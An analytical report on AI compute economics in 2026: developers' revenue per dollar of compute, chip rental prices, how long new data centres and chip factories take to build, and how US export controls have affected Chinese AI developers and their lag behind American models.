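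### What a dollar of compute brings in

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and added the third quarter in an amended filing on 2 November. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed compute rented on short contracts, which cost it much more than compute under its multi-year deals.

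The table compares revenue with compute costs. The compute costs for 2025 are the two companies' reported cloud bills. Anthropic's 2025 revenue is a company projection cited by Epoch AI. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's 2025 revenue comes from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Anthropic's compute cost for the first quarter of 2026 is Sacra's nine-month total minus the later quarters.

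| Developer and period | Revenue | Cost of compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | about $6.8 billion | $0.66 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.80 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

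These ratios include compute used for research, so a developer can raise its ratio by doing less research. They don't measure how profitable it is to serve users.

We can also estimate OpenAI's revenue per chip. The company had about 400,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If it averaged one million over the year, each brought in about $13,000, or $1.50 an hour. That is less than the $1.70 an hour that an H100 rented for in October 2025. But only about half of OpenAI's compute served users, so revenue was about $3 an hour for each H100 equivalent in that half.

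Short contracts made up $5 billion of Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter, about half the total, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic didn't disclose how much more this compute cost than the same capacity on long contracts. A premium of about 50% would explain the whole fall from $2.08 to $1.72, assuming Anthropic had little short-term compute in the second quarter. At that premium, Anthropic would have paid an extra $1.7 billion in three months because it needed chips at short notice.

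The operating loss is weak evidence that Anthropic was struggling to pay for chips. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, and without them the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

### Revenue and chips that grow together

OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, and its spending on compute grew 2.9-fold. Revenue and chips could rise together even if neither affected the other, because a much better model would attract both customers and investors. These figures alone therefore don't show that chips produce revenue or that revenue buys chips.

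Checking whether a developer's chip supply or its revenue rose first does little to show which caused the other. A developer that expects more customers next year orders chips now, so the chips can arrive before the revenue even though it bought them because it expected that revenue.

The relationship between revenue and compute spending is also unstable. METR's economic model assumes that compute grows one-for-one with revenue. Anthropic's compute spending came fairly close to that over those two quarters, rising about 0.84% for every 1% rise in revenue. But the figure was 0.56% in the second quarter and 1.5% in the third, when Anthropic was also paying higher prices.

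Cases where we know why revenue or chip supply changed are better evidence. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company could bring in billions of dollars more in revenue with the compute its own employees used, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Anthropic was also limiting its subscribers' use at peak hours, and it relaxed those limits when it rented SpaceX's data centre. So a shortage of chips was probably limiting its sales at that point.

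Chips seem to have mattered less to Anthropic's revenue by the summer. Its spending on compute rose 77% in the third quarter, but its revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. If customers had still been waiting for capacity, that much more of it should have brought in more money. Some of the new capacity may have arrived too late in the quarter to earn much, and some went to research. Still, the slowdown fits Mowshowitz's view that people liked Anthropic's models less than before. A developer with plenty of chips can lose revenue because its model is worse, and adding serving capacity won't fix that.

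### Investors can pay first

The simplest objection to the revenue loop is that developers buy chips with investors' money, and in 2025 they largely did. OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its $34 billion in costs. Anthropic's projections implied that revenue would cover 46% of about $9.7 billion in costs before interest, tax and depreciation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is nearly four times its 2025 revenue, so current sales didn't limit its spending.

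Anthropic then became much less dependent on new investment. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. In the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Investors' money had become a reserve, which makes the company a safer customer for anyone considering building it a data centre.

Anthropic's reserve of $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit will not last if revenue stops growing. The company expects to pay $69.8 billion under its existing commitments in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Cape Fear Advisors projects revenue of about $82 billion over the same period if growth keeps slowing and $194 billion if growth continues at the third quarter's pace. The commitments would take 85% of revenue in the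 first case and 36% in the second. With no revenue and no other costs, the reserve could cover the commitments for two years.

Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The reserve covers about a sixth of the $895 billion. Williams (2026) concludes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending.

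So for a year or two, investors' money can let a company buy chips that its revenue wouldn't cover, but it probably can't replace sales on this scale indefinitely. Investors are also betting on future sales, so a bad quarter can lead them to invest less long before the company runs out of cash.

A developer's suppliers need finance too. Many of the companies that rent chips to Anthropic borrow to buy them, and Anthropic warns that capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if lenders pull back. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional, or one side can still end them. For example, a $34.9 billion arrangement with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Some suppliers also help to finance Anthropic. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

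Access to finance also affects who gets the chips. For most of 2026, nearly all new capacity went into contracts of up to five years because the big developers and cloud companies could raise money more easily than anyone else, according to SemiAnalysis in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). A young company with growing sales but weak credit could find almost no chips to rent for terms shorter than three years.

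### Who profits from scarcity

A chip shortage might help developers afford more chips if it let them charge more for the work each chip does. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $1.40 to $2.08 in the spring of 2026, while it was rationing users' access. Higher prices may have contributed, but so may better software or a smaller share of compute going to research.

By the autumn, chip owners were gaining more from the shortage than the developers who rented from them. Rents for Nvidia's B200 chips rose 48% from late August, while Anthropic's prices per token fell 49%, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Rivals were cutting prices too, so Anthropic couldn't easily pass on its higher rents to customers.

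A lower price per token doesn't necessarily reduce revenue per chip, since a more efficient model can generate more tokens on each chip. Podcast Digest reports that when Anthropic cut a price, use grew by more than enough to offset the cut. If customers respond that strongly to price, a developer that raises prices because it has too few chips will lose revenue. This is only one price cut by one company, and businesses that have built their work around AI may be less sensitive to price.

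SpaceX gained both as an owner of chips and as the developer of the Grok models. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied $5 billion of its revenue in the third quarter. Because chips were scarce, one developer paid a rival, which could spend the money on more chips.

### Other businesses and governments

Google and Meta can buy chips with their profits from advertising. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about five million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and Meta owned 2.3 million. Meta is a particularly clear exception to the revenue loop, because it owned more computing capacity than OpenAI rented, even though its sales of AI models were far smaller than OpenAI's.

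Even the largest cloud companies are approaching a limit on what they can spend. They have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. Unless profits grow as fast, the companies will have to borrow or slow the growth in spending. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing quickly unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

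Governments could also pay, as Heim conceded for China, but a subsidy helps only if somebody has chips to sell. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $357 million on research compute in a year, by Epoch AI's figures, so a government could double their research compute budgets for another $357 million or so a year. Anthropic spent that much on compute every three or four days in the third quarter of 2026, and matching it would cost nearly $40 billion a year.

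### Why money takes years to become chips

A developer with money can rent existing chips. If everyone wants more, someone has to build data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. Epoch AI estimates how long each takes to build.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
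| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The upgrade takes two years because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the manufacturer then has to install them and learn to make chips with few defects. A new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for permits and other preparation. A data centre can be built much faster. SpaceX's AI business built its first large one in 122 days, though it still had to get the chips from another company's factory.

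The first row of the table assumes that somebody has spare chips, which was unlikely for most of 2026. Even after the market loosened that November, SemiAnalysis described buyers arranging to rent 20,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips starting in February 2027.

Companies can buy access to existing chips much faster than they can add new ones. When Anthropic took over SpaceX's data centre, for example, the world's total number of chips did not change. New capacity depends on orders placed years earlier. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion. A data centre it ordered then would typically have taken one to two years to open, when its revenue was at least twelve times as large. Few managers would have ordered enough capacity for that growth, and even fewer lenders would have financed it. Anthropic filled the gap with expensive short contracts, which it plans to replace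 as its own dedicated data centres open.

Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. On past trends, a developer would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to about 2035. This is a rough guess, and Epoch AI says the waits might grow only half as fast. In the revenue loop, the delay means that a drop in a developer's sales today can reduce its chip stock two or three years later, by which time the developer may have recovered.

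### Falling rents in November 2026

In late November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw signs that rental prices for Nvidia's chips were cooling more broadly. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's current generation, from $15–15.50 an hour per chip to $10–12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid about that much. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the cut lets a small developer rent 39% more chips on the same budget.

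SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market price, or $2.2 billion a year in total. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX come to about $37 billion a year at full delivery, so it was giving up a small part of what it rents. The decision also fits Anthropic's plan to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity, and doesn't show that the company needed fewer chips overall.

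Brokers gave The Information more direct signs of a surplus. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Neither report gives the number of idle chips.

Contract rents for Nvidia's newest chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for most of the contracts SemiAnalysis tracks. An index of actual rental deals from the company Ornn had the B300 down 24% since mid-October. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand:

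- Nvidia and several smaller cloud companies are bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
- SpaceX is building three gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short contracts.
- About 300 megawatts that overseas customers had rented needs new tenants, because of a new American export rule.

At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, those 300 megawatts amount to about 275,000 H100 equivalents. Diverting these chips from customers abroad eases the American shortage but doesn't increase the world's supply.

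Elon Musk replied that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast connections, but still rising steeply for large, well-connected ones. SpaceX owns large clusters, so it benefits if people believe this. But Musk also said that SpaceX wanted to rent GB300s that were already running, so that it could move Grok's users onto them and keep one of its own data centres entirely for training. SpaceX would have no reason to do this if it had chips to spare.

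Rents also remained high compared with the spring. SpaceX's reduced price for the H200 was more than twice what an H100 had cost in March. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, which probably explains only part of the difference.

The evidence therefore suggests that prices have fallen from a peak, with small buyers benefiting first and large clusters still scarce. Supply should grow further in 2027, when JPMorgan expects manufacturers to ship 23.3 million AI chips, up from 16.3 million in 2026. If the shortage is ending, rents for large clusters should fall too, and developers should start to relax the limits on their users without first having to rent another company's data centre.

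## Export controls on China as a test of the whole chain

A developer's revenue and its stock of chips usually grow together, so company accounts can't show which causes which. Export controls are better evidence because the US government reduced China's chip supply for national security reasons, rather than because Chinese developers were losing customers or running out of ideas. The controls also affected every developer, cloud provider and customer in one country at once, which makes them the closest thing to a natural experiment on a whole AI ecosystem.

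The export controls are a seriously flawed test. The test covers only one country, and nobody knows how China's AI industry would have done without the controls. The US government also tightened the rules in steps, sometimes with months of warning, and Chinese companies found ways around most of them.

### What the controls blocked and what got through

The United States banned exports of leading AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by modifying its chips slightly to fit under the limits and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim blames errors in the rules for allowing these sales and says the chips enabled DeepSeek's rise.

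Nvidia's later chip for China, the H20, was slow at arithmetic but good at running trained models. Nvidia sold more than a million H20s there in 2024, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips, according to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. The US government began requiring export licences for the H20 in April 2025. By July, Nvidia had announced that it would get them, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

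Chinese companies also stocked up before restrictions took effect. In December 2024 the US restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Heim says the industry had leaked the plan in July, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile enough for several years.

The biggest failure happened in Taiwan. US rules barred Huawei from using TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, but TSMC made processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, for a Chinese company that passed them to Huawei. Heim estimates about 3 million dies, and Blablová and Rahman estimate over 2 million. Two dies make one Ascend 910C, which has about 76% of an H100's advertised speed, so the dies were enough for 0.8 to 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Zakaria's 2026 count put all of China's domestically made chips at 0.9 million. If that count includes the TSMC dies, much of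 the compute it treats as domestic relied on dies made in Taiwan.

Smuggling looked minor by comparison in 2025, when estimates were in the tens of thousands of chips. Zakaria's later figure was about 450,000 H100 equivalents, so either smuggling had grown sharply or the earlier estimates had missed most of it.

Renting chips abroad became the largest source, at about a million H100 equivalents. A Chinese company could use Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia without importing any. For example, the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). After the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese developers still trained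 their best models mostly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, through partners abroad.

According to Zakaria, smuggling and overseas rental supplied about half of China's compute. The export controls have therefore tested the effects of a partial shortage, in which the United States has five or six times as much compute as China.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have not fallen further and further behind, at least on public tests, although they should have if a chip shortage compounds. Using its Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but that Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months.

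Later estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, used nine benchmarks it had committed to in advance, some of them unpublished. It found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with models that were two months old.

In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated K3's lag on two indexes. The shorter lag comes from the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights short programming and agent tasks.

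| Comparison | Date | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best models on Epoch AI's index | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's tests | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Kimi K3, estimated on Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. It was 2.7% in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of about 3% for October.

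These percentages don't measure how many months one model trails another. In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, 6% below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. An earlier Google model had scored 144.0 in March, so the 6% gap corresponded to a lag of about eight months.

We can roughly convert a lag in months into a compute handicap. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, as in earlier estimates for the industry, training becomes 7.5 times as effective each year. A seven-month lag is then equivalent to a 3.2-fold handicap, and the extremes of four and fourteen months to about twofold and tenfold. In their best models, Chinese developers have apparently made up part of a five- or sixfold compute shortage, though the compute in those models may not grow at the same rate as the total.

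The gap may have narrowed recently. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. This is evidence against the strongest version of the chain, in which a lasting chip shortage soon causes a growing lag.

The public tests may understate China's lag, though, because American developers had stronger models that they had not fully released. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models would need about 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, more than twice K3's lag at its release. The 11 months is the time China would need to reach the current American level, while the lags in the table are how long ago American models were at the Chinese level. If American progress is speeding up, the first measure gives a longer gap.

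### Fewer models at home, more users abroad

Heim expected a chip shortage to limit the number of companies at the frontier before it hurt the best model. Stanford counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones (Caixin Global, 2026). China produced 60% as many models as the US with less than a fifth of the compute, so it was less far behind in the number of models than in compute.

The field is narrowing, however. The Shanghai conference featured over 100 models in 2025, but Graylin and colleagues report that the number fell dramatically in 2026. This fits Heim's prediction, but it would probably have happened anyway. Baidu's chief executive had already complained that China had too many language models, and most new industries lose companies as they mature.

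The prediction about reach abroad has been less accurate. According to *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026), Chinese open models account for a third of the world's use of language models, up from almost nothing in late 2024. That figure is probably too high if it comes from a marketplace such as OpenRouter, since most people who use Claude or ChatGPT don't go through one. But the growth is real, and CAISI also found a rapid rise in global use of Chinese models.

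Open weights explain how China could gain so many users despite its shortage of chips. When a company in Texas downloads a Chinese model, it runs the model on its own chips. The Chinese developer needs no extra compute to reach that customer, but it also gets no payment and usually no data. A chip shortage can therefore reduce the revenue and data that developers get per user without reducing the number of users.

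Releasing a model openly doesn't guarantee that many people will use it. According to CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a tenth as many downloads after one month as DeepSeek-R1 had a month after its own release.

Chinese users pay little for text services, and developers increasingly depend on sales abroad, which require chips if the developer hosts the model. DeepSeek has avoided this problem so far. Graylin and colleagues describe the company as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation based on expected state support.

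### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. R1 became the best-known argument against the importance of chips because it appeared to cost $6 million. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little further training compute.

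The next table uses Epoch AI's data to compare R1 with other models. The GPT-5 compute figure is speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
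| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training compute. Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size, and training R1 to reason had improved it by an unusually large amount. Even so, R1 showed that the compute used in a final training run is a poor guide to a model's quality, and that a developer can catch up quickly once it knows a method works.

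The $6 million figure for DeepSeek's model roughly matches the cost of the final pretraining run, at $2 for each of about 2.7 million chip-hours, so DeepSeek did not show that a developer can do frontier research for that amount. In the four budgets for which Epoch AI or the developers gave figures, final runs took 10–23% of research and development compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the compute behind the model cost about $26–63 million.

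R1 was also a test of the leaky early controls, since DeepSeek trained it on H800s, one of the chips Nvidia had modified for China. OpenAI had found out first that reasoning models worked, so R1 is better evidence about what it costs to follow another lab than about what it costs to lead. A good model also doesn't show that its developer can serve it to users, and DeepSeek was limiting free users in November 2026 because it lacked capacity.

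### Does scarcity produce better algorithms?

Scarcity may have helped Chinese research, because developers with few chips have good reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek found two important ways to do so. Its "multi-head latent attention" reduces the memory a model needs for long conversations, and its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, saves the compute of running a second model to judge each attempt. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was also cheaper to use than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of CAISI's seven cost tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

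Z.ai made an even larger claim in November 2026. It released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and said a new design let the model perform like those with two to three trillion. If that is right, the company has saved a lot of compute, at least for serving users.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI accepts that scarcity encourages efficiency but doubts that it favours developers with fewer chips overall. Developers with many chips can test more ideas, and some inventions, like the transformer, save more compute at larger scales. They can also pay researchers more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior research scientists around $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays $100,000–200,000.

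In the table, the best Chinese scores rose by nearly six points in under ten months, from R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking, with almost no increase in training compute. Since a 2.7-fold increase in compute usually adds 6.5 points, this gain implies that Chinese training became about three times as efficient per year. Comparing R1 with Qwen3 instead gives about fourfold. The common estimate for the whole industry is threefold per year, and a newer one is tenfold, so Chinese developers seem to have kept pace with the industry but not clearly improved faster. These comparisons are rough, because each score has an error of two or three points and some of the gain came from distillation.

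Ideas also spread between laboratories. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Its version, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the idea of reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

Ho argues that these spillovers go both ways. American developers can read DeepSeek's papers and use its methods on far more chips, so a Chinese developer that publishes its methods gives away much of the advantage it gets from using chips efficiently. Copying also takes time, since a developer that learns of an invention still has to train a new model, which might take three months. And Z.ai and MiniMax spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were enough.

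This explains why China's lag has stayed fairly constant. If a follower copies each important idea after about the same delay, it will stay about the same number of months behind, even if its own research is getting weaker and it depends more and more on the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. A follower that mostly copies would slow down too, while one with strong research of its own would catch up.

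In April 2026 Ho thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of the export controls and because China would struggle to expand its own chip production quickly. Ho thought the American boom in data centres might even widen it. When Kimi K3 came out three months later, its lag on Epoch AI's index was still within the old range of four to fourteen months. That doesn't refute the forecast, but it is little evidence that the gap is widening.

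### The rule of 19 November 2026

The US government has now issued a rule aimed at overseas rental of AI chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works.

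Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by dividing a large order among several sites.

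A Chinese developer could still train a model like R1 without exceeding the limit. Training it on 760 H100s running at 35% of peak speed would take just under six months. But a run of 10^26 operations, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would take the same chips about 12 years.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Another part makes it harder for a chip factory to accept an unapproved designer's assurance that a processor isn't meant for AI. Huawei had exploited a similar weakness to buy from TSMC.

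Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they all lost those customers, China would lose up to 37% of its compute by Zakaria's count, including many of the chips its developers use for their best models. Capacity equal to about 275,000 H100s already needs new tenants, according to SemiAnalysis. That is a little over a quarter of what Chinese companies were renting.

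### Moonshot's forecast and Z.ai's delay

Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. This is the most direct evidence so far that losing chips slows a leading Chinese developer, but it is a forecast from anonymous sources. A company might also exaggerate the damage to get the rule relaxed, or understate it to reassure investors.

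The forecast is plausible if Moonshot rents most of its compute abroad. Researchers' opinions and research budgets imply elasticities of 0.43 to 0.67, which means a developer would have to lose 64% to 80% of its compute for its research to slow to half speed. If releases mainly have to wait for large training runs, losing half of its compute would be enough.

Z.ai has already delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights that it had planned to release in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation at American companies had held it up. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027, but the rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't be the main reason the model was already late.

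Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead. It built the model on an existing base, which takes much less compute than training a larger one from scratch. If GLM-5.4 is as good as Z.ai says, users might hardly notice the substitution. But a developer can improve an old base only so much, and Z.ai could also have used GLM-5.5 as a stronger teacher to train its smaller models.

### Other causes that changed at the same time

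The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes limits on chips and on distillation (training a model on a rival model's answers) as tightening at the same time. If Chinese releases slow in 2027, it will be hard to say how much each limit contributed. The limits also interact, because a developer that can't use a rival's answers has to generate more of its own training data, which takes chips.

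Money is another possible cause. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in the year covered by Stanford's index and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web. Given that gap, many Chinese developers would have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls. The controls may have frightened off some investors, but weak demand predates them. Chinese firms often build their own software instead of paying for it, and the angel investor Jun Xu told Ngai and Leung that the country's AI problem is demand rather than chips or models.

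Other changes have helped China and may have hidden some of the damage from export controls. Fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States, and China trains one and a half to two times as many AI-related PhDs as the United States. Local governments offer start-ups vouchers that typically cover 20–50% of their compute costs, according to MERICS. The central government has pushed companies towards domestic chips, which supports Huawei but creates extra engineering work for developers. The measured seven-month lag is the net result of all these influences.

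The new rule allows a better comparison because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. Moonshot apparently depends heavily on overseas chips. A developer that trains on chips inside China would lose much less, though it would have similar investors and face the same American safeguards against distillation. If the companies that rent chips abroad slow down much more than those that train in China after February 2027, chips are probably the reason. This comparison is possible only if the companies publish where they train, and those with the most to lose are the least likely to do so.

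### Can China make its own chips?

Making chips in China is the one way around the controls that Washington couldn't block with another rule about sales. Huawei's chips have improved quickly. According to Blablová and Rahman, the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast by 2025.

The harder problem is making enough chips. Huawei aimed to produce 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, equivalent to 150,000–300,000 H100s by their advertised speed. The world added at least 12 million H100 equivalents that year, so Huawei's target was between 1% and 3% of the total. Fewer than half the 7-nanometre chips produced by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC, so SMIC has to process nearly twice as much silicon for the same number of working chips. Huawei already has access to as much as 70% of SMIC's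 capacity at that level, so it can't grow much by taking capacity from other Chinese designers. High-bandwidth memory is a second bottleneck, and the stockpile will eventually run out.

Developers also find Huawei's chips hard to use. The chips crash often, and code written for Nvidia's software needs a lot of work before it runs on Huawei's. Of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Even poor chips can free good ones for research in this way, so the shortage is less severe than it looks from a simple count.

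In July 2026, Chinese engineers told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were still about two generations behind. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 system. This can speed up a large training run but does much less to reduce the cost of each token. A developer could therefore train a flagship model on the system and still find serving millions of people expensive.

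According to projections in the US Congress, China will produce a chip as good as Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began shipping it. Heim also estimated a four-year lag in 2025, so on this projection Chinese chips would improve without catching up. Chinese contacts at the conference thought the country was about five years from a usable version of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that make the most advanced chips. The third phase of the government's main chip fund, announced in 2024, is worth 340 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. That is more than Epoch AI's $30 billion estimate for a major factory upgrade but far less than the $300 billion for a new leading-edge factory.

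The controls may also speed up China's development of alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, and their engineers then help find faults in Huawei's software. Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 90% to 50% by May 2025, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in arguing that the controls help its Chinese rivals. Graylin and colleagues think the controls cause real difficulties but that tightening them further now achieves less, because Chinese adaptations are becoming permanent.

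Revenue matters little to Chinese developers while a ban keeps them from buying chips. If Chinese factories eventually make enough good chips to sell freely, the developers with the most money will get them, and Chinese companies with few paying customers at home will need foreign sales or state funding.
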